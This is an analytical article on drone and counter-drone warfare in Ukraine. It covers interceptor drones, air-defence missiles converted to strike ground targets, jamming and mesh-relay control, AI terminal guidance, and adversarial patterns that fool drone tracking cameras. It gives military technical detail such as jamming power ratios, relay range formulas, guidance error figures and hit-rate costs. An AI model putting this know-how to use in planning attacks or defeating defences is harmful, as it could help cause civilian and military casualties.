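On the figures above, the defence gained an advantage that lasted about half a year, from December 2025 to May 2026. Ukraine started losing that advantage in June but had recovered some of it by December 2026.

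The defence did gain on Jervis's first measure, since every interceptor row in the cost table has a ratio below one. But the argument that such a ratio calms an arms race depends on the attacker continuing to buy the same weapon. Russia instead bought a faster one, after which the Geran-2 ratio had little bearing on the contest. A favourable ratio gives the attacker a reason to change weapons, which may well shorten the time the advantage lasts.

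Russia also shifted toward missiles. In July 2026 it fired 253 cruise missiles and 123 ballistic missiles, the highest combined monthly total since 2022. Ukraine stopped 68 per cent of the cruise missiles and 28 per cent of the ballistic missiles. The monitor estimates that drones' share of the total destruction fell from around 40 per cent in 2025 to 28 per cent that month. Interceptor drones can do little against ballistic missiles, and Ukraine was short of Patriot missiles after the war with Iran had used up so many. Ukraine had become much better at stopping drones, but Ukrainians as a whole were no safer. By the United Nations' count, civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 per cent higher than a year before.

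A defender can intercept most incoming drones and still suffer major damage, as Ukraine's attacks on Russia show. Bronk writes that Russia stops most of the hundreds of drones in each Ukrainian wave. The few that get through regularly cause major damage because oil and gas plants burn easily and are hard to protect. Attacking such targets can be worthwhile even if nearly all the drones are lost.

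This evidence suggests that cheap interceptors can beat cheap drones at an acceptable price, which is more than many people expected in 2024. But they gave Ukraine an advantage for only months, and after that the outcome depended on which side could redesign and mass-produce its drones faster.

Of the three tests, the interceptors do best on use, because Ukrainian crews fire them at drones heading for Ukrainian cities and troops. The effect test is harder to pass. Bronk told Breaking Defense that sparing fighters from drone-hunting would save their flying hours and missiles for intercepting cruise missiles and strike missions. The F-16s that hunt drones also drop glide bombs behind Russian lines, so each Shahed that a $4,000 interceptor destroys leaves Ukraine with a little more capacity to attack. Few people would object to that in a country under invasion, but it would worry a neighbour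 in peacetime. On design, Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that the Alexa Spatium can also engage helicopters and ground targets.

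## Air-defence weapons turned against ground targets

Russia has fired air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities since 2022, and by the summer of 2026 they were its most-used ballistic weapon. The missiles come from the S-300 and S-400, mobile systems designed to shoot down aircraft. Russia fired 228 ballistic and hypersonic missiles at Ukraine in July and the first eight days of August 2026. Of these, 123 were RM-48Us launched from S-400s, according to Ukrainian prosecutors' data in The Straits Times' *Russia adapts a training missile to lead its ballistic onslaught of Ukraine* (2026).

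The RM-48U is normally a practice target for air-defence crews. *RM-48U Missiles Make Up More Than Half of Ballistic and Hypersonic Missiles* (Safronov, 2026) explains that manufacturers build it from retired S-300 and S-400 missiles, with instruments or ballast in place of the warhead. Russia fits it with a 199 kg warhead for strikes. The first reports of such strikes came in January 2026, and within about six months the RM-48U had become the main ballistic threat to Ukraine.

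### From a radar track to a map coordinate

When an S-300 battery fires at an aircraft, its radar tracks and illuminates the target. A receiver in the missile's nose picks up the reflection, and the missile steers toward it. The reflection gets stronger as the missile approaches, so steering errors shrink. The missile doesn't need a direct hit, because the warhead bursts nearby and its fragments tear through the aircraft's thin skin.

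A building is much harder for the radar to single out because the ground around it also reflects the signal, and beyond the radio horizon the radar can't detect it. The crew therefore gives the missile a fixed point to fly to. The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* concludes that the missile probably gets there by inertial guidance, calculating its position from its own measured accelerations, with corrections by radio. This is accurate enough for a large target such as an industrial site.

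Inertial errors grow with the square of the flight time, whereas homing errors shrink. An accelerometer error of a thousandth of gravity puts the missile about 70 metres off after two minutes and about 280 metres off after four. Satellite navigation should remove that drift, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia’s new tactic for bombarding Kyiv* reports that Russia seems to have replaced the homing head with a satellite receiver. StrategyPage's *Turning SAMs Into SSMs* (2022) adds that the missile normally destroys itself if it misses, to protect people below, and that crews disable this feature for ground attack.

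Russia now has separate units for steering the RM-48U by radio and by satellite navigation, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ballistic ‘Frankenstein’* (2026). The radio horizon limits the range of the radio-guided missiles, so Russia mostly uses satellite-guided ones, which can fly up to 400 km.

The prosecutors' experts found that RM-48Us miss by about 300 metres on average. If the misses are normally distributed and scatter evenly around the aim point, fewer than one missile in a hundred lands within 30 metres of it. A missile with an average miss of 30 metres would land that close more than half the time. The prosecutors did not explain why the error is so large, but Ukrainian jamming of satellite signals may contribute to it.

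The warhead is also poorly suited to ground attack, because it scatters preformed metal cubes that do limited damage to a factory wall but are deadly to people in the open. On 5 August 2026 Russian missiles killed eight people in the Brovary district near Kyiv, some of them on a railway platform. Ukrainian investigators attributed the platform strike to an RM-48U, and satellite images showed damage to a warehouse complex nearby. Russia's defence ministry said it had hit a logistics centre that stored drone components. Both accounts may be true, since the missile usually misses by hundreds of metres and could have hit the platform when aimed at the warehouses.

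### Why Russia uses them anyway

Russia gains mostly by saving its better missiles. As RM-48U launches rose in July, launches of the Iskander, its main short-range ballistic missile, fell from more than 100 a month to 38. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI told Reuters that Russia was keeping Iskanders for the winter, and that the converted RM-48Us also use up Ukraine's remaining interceptors. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026), a US research group, reported that Ukraine had so few Patriots by then that it stopped only one of 27 Iskander and S-400 missiles on the night of 31 July.

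The supply is limited, however. ISW cites Ukrainian estimates that Russia had more than 400 S-300 and S-400 missiles in stock in July and produces about 40 S-400 missiles a month. With that production, the stock would last about nine months at July's rate of 87 RM-48Us a month, assuming Russia could use all of it this way.

Range mattered more in the earlier strikes. In May 2024 Russia hit Kharkiv, about 30 km from the border, with 25 S-300 and S-400 missiles. At the start of June Ukraine destroyed a battery on the Russian side, and the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, recorded no more such strikes on the city in the period that followed. Ukraine's attack was defensive in purpose because it protected Kharkiv, but it clearly fails the design and use tests.

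Russia has since made the role permanent. Defense Express' *Russia Has Up to 17 S-400 Launchers Adapted to Fire RM-48U Missiles* reports up to 17 modified launchers in five units in the Bryansk and Rostov regions.

Ukraine has also used its old air-defence missiles against ground targets. The War Zone's *Is Ukraine Using Old S-200 SAMs In The Land-Attack Role?* describes a video, apparently of a Soviet-era S-200 missile, diving almost vertically onto a target in Russia's Bryansk region. According to Trench Art's *Ukrainian Forces Prep Their 8-Ton Strike Missiles at Night*, the restored S-200 has both struck ground targets and shot down two Russian warplanes. The same system has therefore been used for both attack and defence.

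### Older conversions

These systems could attack ground targets long before the war. EMPR's *Russia's S-400 Arsenal* reports that in May 2011 three Russian regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets during an exercise, and that the military said all of them hit. Crews on a test range know the coordinates and face no jamming, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy in war. But it does mean the S-300 was never purely defensive by design, even while Russia sold it as air defence. CSIS's *S-300* lists sixteen states that possess the main version, including Iran, Syria and Venezuela.

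The United States had the same option in the Cold War. A ground computer steered the Nike Hercules, which guarded American and allied cities from 1958, by radio. For ground attack, the crew gave the computer fixed coordinates instead of a radar track, and the computer guided the missile to a point above the target and ordered a dive. The Talos, a naval air-defence missile, could also hit land targets. Both missiles could carry a nuclear warhead, so an error of a few hundred metres mattered much less. Russia has the same accuracy problem with conventional warheads and compensates by firing many missiles.

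Other governments developed dedicated ballistic missiles from air-defence missiles. South Korea tested one based on the Nike Hercules in 1978, and the next year the United States got South Korea to accept a range limit of 180 km. China turned its copy of the Soviet S-75 into a short-range ballistic missile and sold it to Iran. Iraq built the Al Samoud 2 around S-75 engines. In early 2003 UN inspectors found that it could fly beyond the 150 km that the Security Council allowed, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them before the US-led invasion.

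The South Korean and Iraqi limits capped a missile's range, whatever its owner called it. Inspectors can measure range in a flight test, but they can't measure the owner's intention, which is part of what "air defence" describes.

### An interceptor drone, part by part

Interceptor drones are much smaller but raise the same question. Most of their parts would work in an attack drone, but the combination is poorly suited to hitting ground targets.

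| Part | What carries over to attack | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | It can dive on a vehicle as well as on a Shahed | A slim body built for speed has little room for a payload |
| Motors | Both kinds of drone use similar electric motors | Motors chosen for top speed waste energy when carrying weight slowly |
| Battery | The cells are the same | It lasts minutes, too short to search or wait for a target |
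| Camera | A thermal camera also shows warm engines on the ground | Trees and buildings hide vehicles, while the sky hides little |
| Seeker software | Following a chosen object from frame to frame | Recognising a Shahed, which is no help in finding a truck |
| Warhead | Fragments can kill people and damage light vehicles | A small charge does little to armour or buildings |
| Operator | Flying fast by video | Finding targets on the ground and working with ground troops |
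| Factory | Workers, suppliers and assembly lines | Frames and tests designed for interception |

Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the same drone needs about nine times as much battery energy per kilometre at 370 km/h as at 120 km/h. A streamlined body offsets some of this. The JetKiller would use up its 30 km range in under five minutes at top speed, so its advertised 15 minutes of flight must assume a much slower pace. An attack pilot often needs the longer flight time to look for a target or wait for one to leave cover.

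The Russian Upyr ("vampire") family gives the clearest comparison, because one factory makes both the strike and interceptor versions. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026), the manufacturer claims a range of up to 50 km and a payload of up to 12 kg for the strike models. A JetKiller carries half a kilogram. The Upyr interceptor flies up to 30 km at up to 300 km/h.

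Hitting the target at high speed adds little destructive power. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian firm develops AI drone hunter that re-engages until target is hit* describes the Dancer, an interceptor that weighs 6.8 kg at take-off, carries a 1 kg warhead and reaches 450 km/h. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about a fortieth of the energy released by half a kilogram of TNT, which is plenty to break up a drone in flight but would do very little to a bunker.

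Recognition is harder than tracking to transfer to ground targets. An operator of the Bumblebee V2, an interceptor in US trials, told Janes that interception is easier at altitude because the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees. A vehicle under those trees would be even harder to recognise. Skyfall says the software on its newer P1-SUN Long lets the drone detect and capture targets faster than the human eye, and Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* (2026) gives a detection range of up to 1 km for Shahed-type drones. But Shaheds are easier to recognise than trucks, which come in many models and can hide, because Shaheds have a standard shape and fly alone against the sky.

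The tracking software that takes over after lock-on needs to change much less, since attack drones already track targets this way. The Dancer's software also lets it circle and attack again after a miss without new commands, which would be useful against a moving vehicle too. The control link can also be used for ground attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone crew sets new record by destroying 120 Russian targets overnight* describes a Wild Hornets system that lets Sting pilots work far from the launch site, which protects an attacking crew as much as a defending one.

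A trained interceptor pilot could probably learn to hit vehicles faster than an attack pilot could learn to hit Shaheds. Interception is "fundamentally different from strike missions", according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* (2026), because crews have to judge height and closing speed in seconds, often at night. Bower and Martire (2026), in *Interceptor Training and Employment*, similarly conclude from a US Army course on the P1-Sun that interception needs disciplined operators, crew tactics and a complete system on the ground, and that buying another drone is not enough. An attack on a parked truck needs no radar picture and much less precise timing, so most of what makes interception difficult would be unnecessary.

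Drone factories can easily convert from one type of drone to another, as Ukraine's already have. Its FPV industry began with strike drones, often assembled to suit a single military unit. Over 2025 it standardised interceptor production around speed, climb and accuracy in the last seconds of flight, and by January 2026 it was making 1,500 interceptors a day. Switching back would probably be easier, since strike drones are simpler.

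### What armies have actually converted

There is almost no public evidence of interceptor drones hitting ground targets. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that the Alexa Spatium can engage ground targets, but this describes a capability and does not show that it has been used that way. The published tallies for the Sting and the P1-Sun count drones destroyed in the air.

*Ukrainian Sting interceptor drones have destroyed 900 Russian targets* (Hubina, 2025) also lists 153 tanks, 231 armoured vehicles and more than 1,000 Russian soldiers killed. Those figures cover everything Wild Hornets makes, including its strike drones, so they are not a count of what the Sting hit. The article is good evidence that one small manufacturer can supply both interceptors and strike drones at once.

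The lack of ground attacks with the Sting probably has little to do with its design. An ordinary FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, carries more than the $2,000 Sting and stays in the air longer, so a commander who wants to destroy a truck has no reason to use a Sting. Armies tend to convert what they have too much of into what they lack. Russia turned retired air-defence missiles against ground targets to save its Iskanders. It also had a strike-drone industry and a shortage of interceptors, so it converted strike drones into interceptors.

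The Ural Drone Plant developed the Upyr-PVO interceptor from its strike-drone family and unveiled it in August 2026. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel said the interceptor made four interceptions in four sorties on 16 November, against Ukrainian drones flying at about 200 km/h, with an operator steering by hand until impact. That success rate is unreliable because it comes from a propaganda channel and covers only four sorties. The channel also said that one of the interceptors carried an anti-personnel mine because no standard warhead of the right weight was available.

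By that logic, Ukrainian interceptors might turn up in ground attacks if Russia keeps replacing propeller-driven Shaheds with jets. Ukraine could then have tens of thousands of interceptors that are too slow for their original purpose. They would be cheap surplus weapons, much as retired S-300 missiles were for Russia. With half a kilogram of explosive each, they would do little damage to armour, but they could still hit parked vehicles, antennas or people.

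Ukraine has extended the reach of its interceptors by launching them from aircraft. In *Ukraine launches P1-Sun and Sting interceptor drones from aircraft*, Levytska quotes the pilot Tymur Fatkullin calling the air-launched P1-Sun a "low-cost air-to-air missile". Wild Hornets said it had spent more than six months on trials with Stings launched from an An-28, a small transport plane. The targets are still Shaheds, but an interceptor with a 30 km range can reach much farther when an aircraft first carries it hundreds of kilometres.

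Conversely, Russia has put air-defence weapons on attack drones. *Ukrainian STING Drone Downs Russian Shahed UAV Armed with R-60 Missile, Video* (Petriv, 2026) describes a Shahed with a heat-seeking air-to-air missile mounted on top. A remote operator watches through two cameras and fires when an aircraft or helicopter appears, and the missile then homes in by itself from up to 7 or 8 km. Petriv counted three confirmed cases by mid-January 2026. The missile protects the Shahed from the aircraft and helicopters that hunt it.

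### How well design limits hold

A limit on a weapon reassures a neighbour only if removing it takes time and leaves visible signs, which together give the kind of warning Jervis described. The limits on counter-drone weapons differ greatly in both respects. The times below are rough judgements, as nobody has published measurements.

Training recognition software only on aircraft is among the weakest ways to keep air-defence drones from being used against ground targets. It would stop a soldier who has no access to the training process, but not the developer. Retraining the software on ground vehicles might take weeks, or less for a company that already makes attack drones, and an update could then reach a whole fleet in a day without visibly changing the drones. The limit doesn't apply to models that a pilot can fly by hand. A supplier could build drones that run only software it has digitally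 signed, so that the supplier, not the owner, would decide whether to allow ground targets. That would help restrict exported drones, but not those used by the supplier's own army.

**Interceptors without warheads** make sense over airports and crowds. AFRL's *PALADIN MULTI-MISSION UAS* describes a US Air Force interceptor built on a commercial drone and meant to cause little collateral damage. The Allag-E, from the Emirati company EDGE, uses a cutting disk, according to Electronics360's *This interceptor aircraft can find and kill drones flying at 124 mph* (2026). But commercial pressure pushes companies to add warheads. The American company Anduril first made the Anvil, which rams its target, and then the Anvil-M, which carries an explosive charge. Defense Advancement's *New Variant of Counter-UAS Interceptor Platform* attributes the change to combat experience and the need to stop larger,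 faster drones. A proper redesign would take a manufacturer months, but judging by the mine on the Upyr, soldiers who are short of warheads would probably improvise much sooner.

Fixed mounts are a better safeguard, since a gun bolted to the roof of a power station can fire only at what comes near it. The owner could move it in days or weeks, but satellites or inspectors might notice. However, fixing a launcher in place limits only its location, and its range depends on the missile loaded into it. The American missile-defence site at Deveselu in Romania uses a ground version of the launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Washington said that the site lacked the software and equipment to fire them. Russia did not believe it, and in August 2019 the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family on land in California. In early 2022, Washington offered in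 a written reply to Russia to discuss a way of confirming that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian and Polish sites. Inspection would have been much better than the earlier assurances, but the invasion of Ukraine ended the discussion.

An interceptor's short range is a physical limit that software updates can't remove. A manufacturer would need a new aircraft, which takes months to years, but some are already building one for good defensive reasons. According to Janes, Airbus is developing LOAD, a reusable interceptor with a range of more than 100 km that searches for attack drones on its own but needs a person's approval to engage them. The extra range lets one site protect a much larger area and reach much further into a neighbour's airspace. Launching interceptors from aircraft or boats gets round the limit faster, although Wild Hornets needed half a year of trials, which suggests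 it isn't easy.

Custody and export conditions last only as long as whoever holds the weapons or the licence keeps them in place. A government that controls its launchers centrally can change its rules overnight, and a supplier can lift its restrictions just as quickly. A recipient that ignores the conditions risks losing spare parts and ammunition, which strongly deters misuse of complex systems but does little to deter misuse of a $2,000 quadcopter. Controls on components are even easier to evade. Ukrainian intelligence counted 117 foreign electronic components in Russia's RM-48U missile, 95 of them from American manufacturers.

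Ground-based lasers and microwave weapons are the easiest air-defence weapons to keep defensive. A laser can't shoot through a hill or over the horizon, which is only about 8 km away on flat land for a laser mounted five metres high. A microwave weapon is similarly limited, and its beam weakens quickly with distance. Neither can bombard a city from across a border. They could still harm people and equipment nearby, and a 1995 treaty protocol bans lasers designed specifically to blind.

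Mounting such weapons on aircraft removes the limit. In 2009 the US Air Force used a laser on a C-130 transport plane to damage a vehicle on the ground in New Mexico. In 2012 Boeing and the Air Force flew a cruise missile with a microwave weapon over a test range in Utah and knocked out computers in the buildings below. Both were expensive state programmes that took years, and the aircraft would be difficult to hide. A country that buys only ground-based lasers therefore gives its neighbours much more warning of offensive use than one that buys interceptor drones. But lasers are weakest in the same bad weather that kept Ukraine's interceptors on the ground.

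### The European Drone Defence Initiative

The European Union could apply such limits from the start. After about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall" along the eastern border. Governments further west and south objected that a wall in the east would do little for them, and the Commission widened the plan into the European Drone Defence Initiative. A wall is the closest thing to Jervis's purely defensive weapon, which keeps an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land.

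The EU's official drone-defence plan is not purely defensive. The *Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030*, set out by the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief in October 2025, lists sensors and weapons to detect, track and neutralise drones, along with the ability to strike ground targets precisely using drone technology. Initial capacity is due by the end of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027.

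The military argument for that choice is serious. A defence that only waits for drones has to stop nearly all of them, every night, while the attacker picks the time and place. Matt Ross, who heads the US military's counter-drone task force, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that he sees counter-drone equipment as the "last line of defense" and tries to approach every situation as the aggressor. Strikes on launch sites can reduce the number of drones that defences face, as Kallenborn and Plichta also argued.

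Because the initiative includes strike drones, Russia can't tell from its contents whether it is purely defensive. How much that matters is debatable. NATO members already have aircraft and missiles that could hit Russian launch sites, so a few more strike drones add little to the threat. The EU also has no army, and member governments would own the weapons and decide whether to use them. On the other hand, most of the initiative would work without the strike drones, and governments could buy those separately. Including them gives up the easiest way of showing that the rest is defensive, for a fairly small military gain.

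A government could keep all interceptors with a 30 km range at least 30 km behind the border, so that none could reach the other side. This would leave a strip roughly 10 to 17 km wide inside the border where they could not reach incoming drones in time. If a crew launched a 370 km/h interceptor at the moment a Geran-2 crossed, the two would meet about 10 km inside the country. A Geran-4 flying at 500 km/h would get about 17 km inside. Radar can detect drones across the border, so crews could launch earlier and narrow the strip, although any delay in identifying the drone would widen it again. Towns in the strip would need guns, jammers or lasers, whose short range makes them less threatening to a neighbour. The rule would be fairly easy to check from above while the crews stayed put, but they travel in vans and pickup trucks and could reach the border in half an hour.

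## Jamming and the drones built to fly without a radio link

A jammer looks less threatening to people across the border than any other weapon that could protect a border town. It is a radio transmitter that destroys nothing and can't carry a bomb, so by Jervis's standard it is closer to a fortification than to a tank. But attackers in Ukraine have responded to jamming with drones that need no radio signal, and some of these now finish an attack without anyone controlling them.

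### The two links a jammer can cut

Most drones depend on satellite navigation, which gives the autopilot its position, and on a control link, which carries the pilot's commands and usually returns video. According to Wouters (2026), a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, a drone can no longer determine its position when a defender cuts its satellite navigation, and it lands, hovers or flies back to its starting point when the defender cuts its control link. Cutting satellite navigation takes equipment for several frequency bands, because modern drones can use American, Russian, Chinese and European satellites.

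Jamming means transmitting strong noise on the frequency that the drone's receiver uses. Whether it works depends largely on distance, because radio power falls with the square of the distance travelled. At the drone, the jamming is stronger than the control signal by a factor of

(P_j / P_c) × (d_c / d_j)²

where P_j and P_c are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the pilot's radio, and d_j and d_c are their distances from the drone. If both transmit at the same power, with the pilot 10 km away and the jammer 300 metres away, the noise is about 1,100 times stronger than the command. Antennas and hills change the figure a lot, but the advantage always grows as the drone nears the jammer. Satellite signals are even easier to drown out because they come from about 20,000 km away.

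CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes two Russian approaches to jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and large stations with powerful generators cover much wider areas. An FPV drone flying at 120 km/h covers 300 metres in nine seconds, so a portable jammer offers little protection against a drone that can steer without its pilot for that long.

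Spoofing replaces the true satellite signal with a false one, so the receiver gives a wrong position that looks valid and the autopilot acts on it. If the false signal places the drone 5 km east of its true position, the autopilot steers too far west, and the drone ends up 5 km west of its target. When a receiver is jammed, it gives no position, and the autopilot can switch to a backup such as inertial sensors. Spoofing is harder than jamming because the false signals must closely imitate the real ones. Another drawback is that the diverted drone is still armed and will come down somewhere else.

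Jamming also affects bystanders, since it drowns out every receiver within range on the same band. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

### New frequencies, then no radio at all

The easiest way around a jammer is to change frequency. The American company Skydio learned this in 2022, when its X2 reconnaissance drone, which used fixed frequencies, did badly against Russian jamming. The company had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan met little or no jamming.

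A radio that hops quickly between channels is harder to jam. If the link uses 100 channels in an order the defender can't predict, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. Each channel then gets a hundredth of the noise, and by the formula above the jammer's effective range shrinks to a tenth, for example from 300 metres to 30. In August 2026 ISW reported that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a frequency-hopping Russian FPV drone that could fly up to 40 km. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* suggests that a jamming technique that works today may be useless within a month.

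Fibre-optic control removes the radio link. The drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it and carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or for a scanner to detect. ISW has dated Russia's use of these drones to mid-2024 in one report and to autumn 2024 in another. According to ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), they could strike about 7 km behind the front in early spring 2025 and about 20 km by that summer. Russian units used them heavily against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region, then moved to the front around Pokrovsk. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that an engineer at the drone maker Technohawk was concerned that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this technology.

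Ukraine caught up by copying it. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic models made up about a fifth of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used before the change and 70 per cent by September 2026. The National Guard is one branch of the Ukrainian forces, so the share across the whole army may be quite different.

The fibre can snag on trees, and longer-range fibre-optic drones carry only 1.5 to 3 kg of explosive, enough to stop a car but not much more. Radio-controlled drones remained the majority in 2025 because they were simple and cheap. Russian units used fibre-optic drones to destroy jammers so that ordinary radio drones could follow.

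Ukrainian soldiers told reporters in 2025 that small arms were their only effective defence against fibre-optic drones. ISW advised investing urgently in cheap ways of physically destroying them, and a year later it described interceptors as Ukraine's answer. Kallenborn and Plichta expected this shift toward physical weapons, and many of those weapons are much easier to use for attack than a jammer is.

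### Mesh networks and the jammers of Kyiv

Russia's long-range drones developed in the opposite direction. The original Shahed flew to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. It had no control link to jam, but nobody could change its target in flight. Wouters still described the Shahed this way in March 2026, though by then Russia had begun fitting some Shaheds with a link.

The link is a mesh network, in which each drone's radio relays signals for the others. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reported that Russia was rapidly extending this form of control in autumn 2025 and using it to hunt trains. Some Russian drones used Starlink instead until SpaceX blocked unauthorised terminals in early February 2026. Russia then relied more on mesh.

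Range depends mainly on height, because these radios need a nearly clear line of sight. Two antennas can reach each other over a distance of roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A 50-metre mast on Russian territory can therefore reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 70 km away and one at 2,000 metres from about 210 km. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian president, gave a similar limit of 220 km in April 2026 and said that the drone had to be very high up (Ukrainska Pravda, *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones*, 2026). Radar can also detect a high drone from much further away, so any drone Russia uses as a relay loses the advantage of low flight.

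In September 2026 a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the Inkom business centre in Kyiv while sending back live video, despite jammers throughout the city. According to Beskrestnov, cited in Moroziuk's *Very difficult to defeat* (2026), a second jet-powered drone circled nearly 3 km above the site, relaying the signal and filming the strike. Beskrestnov had earlier suspected hidden relays on the ground in Kyiv, according to NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv*, but later ruled out Russian agents.

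The relay flying overhead makes the attacking drone harder to jam. A command from 3 km away arrives about 5,000 times stronger than one sent at the same power from 220 km, so a jammer has to be very close to the drone to drown out the command. Kyiv covers about 840 km², so if each jamming site protects a circle 1 km in radius, the city needs at least 270 sites, even without any overlap.

Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reported on 2 November that the Ukrainian authorities had installed antennas and equipment at hundreds of locations in Kyiv within a few weeks, with all the major manufacturers working around the clock. Beskrestnov, who advised on Ukraine's defence technology and had good reason to present the project as a success, said it had forced the Russians to pause, upgrade their drones and look for other technical solutions. Ukraine's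 published interception figures cover the whole country, so they can't show how much the system has protected Kyiv.

Mesh control has two other weaknesses. Video delay grows with every relay, so dev.ua judges it better suited to stationary targets such as fuel depots than to fast-moving ones. The network also needs enough drones in the air. Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* reported Beskrestnov's claim that the network can still relay after losing 80 per cent of its drones. At that loss rate, if the signal has to cross three stages and ten drones could serve at each, the chance that at least one survives at every stage is about 71 per cent. With three candidates per stage, it falls to about 12 per cent. Shooting down drones therefore weakens control of the survivors, especially in small attacks.

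Russia could get around the Kyiv jammers with drones that choose, or at least follow, their targets without a radio link. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), from November 2026, reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that keep steering to a target after they lose contact with the operator. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets by themselves. Russia was developing such weapons before the Kyiv system existed, so the jammers can't have started the change, though they may have sped it up.

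### How much guidance improves the hit rate

Image guidance took over the last stretch of flight on short-range drones about two years earlier. Ukrainian forces showed drones with machine vision in March 2024. The Russian Tyuvik, a light attack drone that its developers advertise as resistant to jamming, went into serial production in May 2025, according to ISW. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance. By July 2026, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, described the guidance as widespread on FPV drones and new that year on larger drones that strike supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front.

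Lock-on works much as it does in an interceptor. One widely used system, the VGI-9, also has a cruise-control mode that holds height, speed and direction, so the drone can fly through a jammed zone and the pilot can regain control on the other side.

The best published data on hit rates come from CSIS. Its interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Front-line operators also told CSIS that most missions by small FPV drones have a 10–15 per cent chance of success, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30–50 per cent. The table combines these rates with a price of $350 for an ordinary drone, the middle of Just Security's range, and $448 for a guided one, United24 Media's price for the Vyriy-10-TFL-1.

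| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most missions, no guidance | 10–15% | 7–10 | $2,300–3,500 |
| Highly skilled pilots, no guidance | 30–50% | 2–3 | $700–1,200 |
| With guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $560–640 |

These numbers deserve some caution because they are estimates from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the guidance. It is unclear whether they count drones lost before the pilot found a target. They also count a drone as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable" distance, which may disable a tank without destroying it. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the first ten test launches of the TFL-1 guidance module all hit. Ten launches are too few to show that the module always hits, since one with a true success rate of about 75 per cent would hit ten out of ten in roughly one of every 18 such tests.

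Even so, the economics hardly depend on the exact figures. At these prices a guided drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 28 per cent, for example from 15 to just over 19 per cent, and the claimed improvement is more than ten times that.

### Deceiving the camera

Once a drone steers by its own camera, the defender can try to feed the camera misleading images. This is counter-autonomy in the strict sense because it targets the drone's perception rather than its radio.

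Decoys and camouflage are old methods that confuse both recognition software and human operators, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their models on new battlefield data. A decoy's owner doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's software, because the decoy only has to look like a gun or a truck from a kilometre away to the pilot or software that picks the target.

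Adversarial patterns, a newer method, are images that an attacker optimises by computer to produce a particular error in a particular model. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports physical tests of them on drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps a box around the target in its camera image and flies so that the box stays the same size. An object looks twice as large at half the distance, so a pattern that makes the box shrink to half its width will draw the drone in to half its distance. The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, printed such patterns on umbrellas.

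They first tested models whose workings they knew completely. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, moving it forward until the box regained its original size. With the improved pattern, which they tried on two models, the drone came within half a metre every time. The simpler patterns never brought it that close. The paper also reports a 100 per cent success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs started closer than that, so the half-metre result is much more informative.

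They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and never crashed. Two very light drones, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. Only one umbrella worked on these drones. It had one of the simpler patterns, which happened to resemble a standing person. In video tests, the improved patterns scored 53.6 per cent on the models they were made for and 4.0 per cent on the others. The simpler patterns averaged 13.1 per cent on other models.

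For a defender in Ukraine, the results would probably be worse.

- **Secrecy.** The good results needed full knowledge of the model. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software, and CSIS notes that this slows copying considerably. An enemy can also capture a drone, but by the time it has printed and distributed a pattern, its opponent may have updated the software. United24 Media says an update to the TFL-1 takes minutes.
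- **Distance.** A camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree view shows a one-metre umbrella as about 60 pixels across at 10 metres, but only one or two at 400 metres, where the TFL-1 can already lock on. The pattern can't affect the lock-on, and has only the last few seconds of the dive in which to work.
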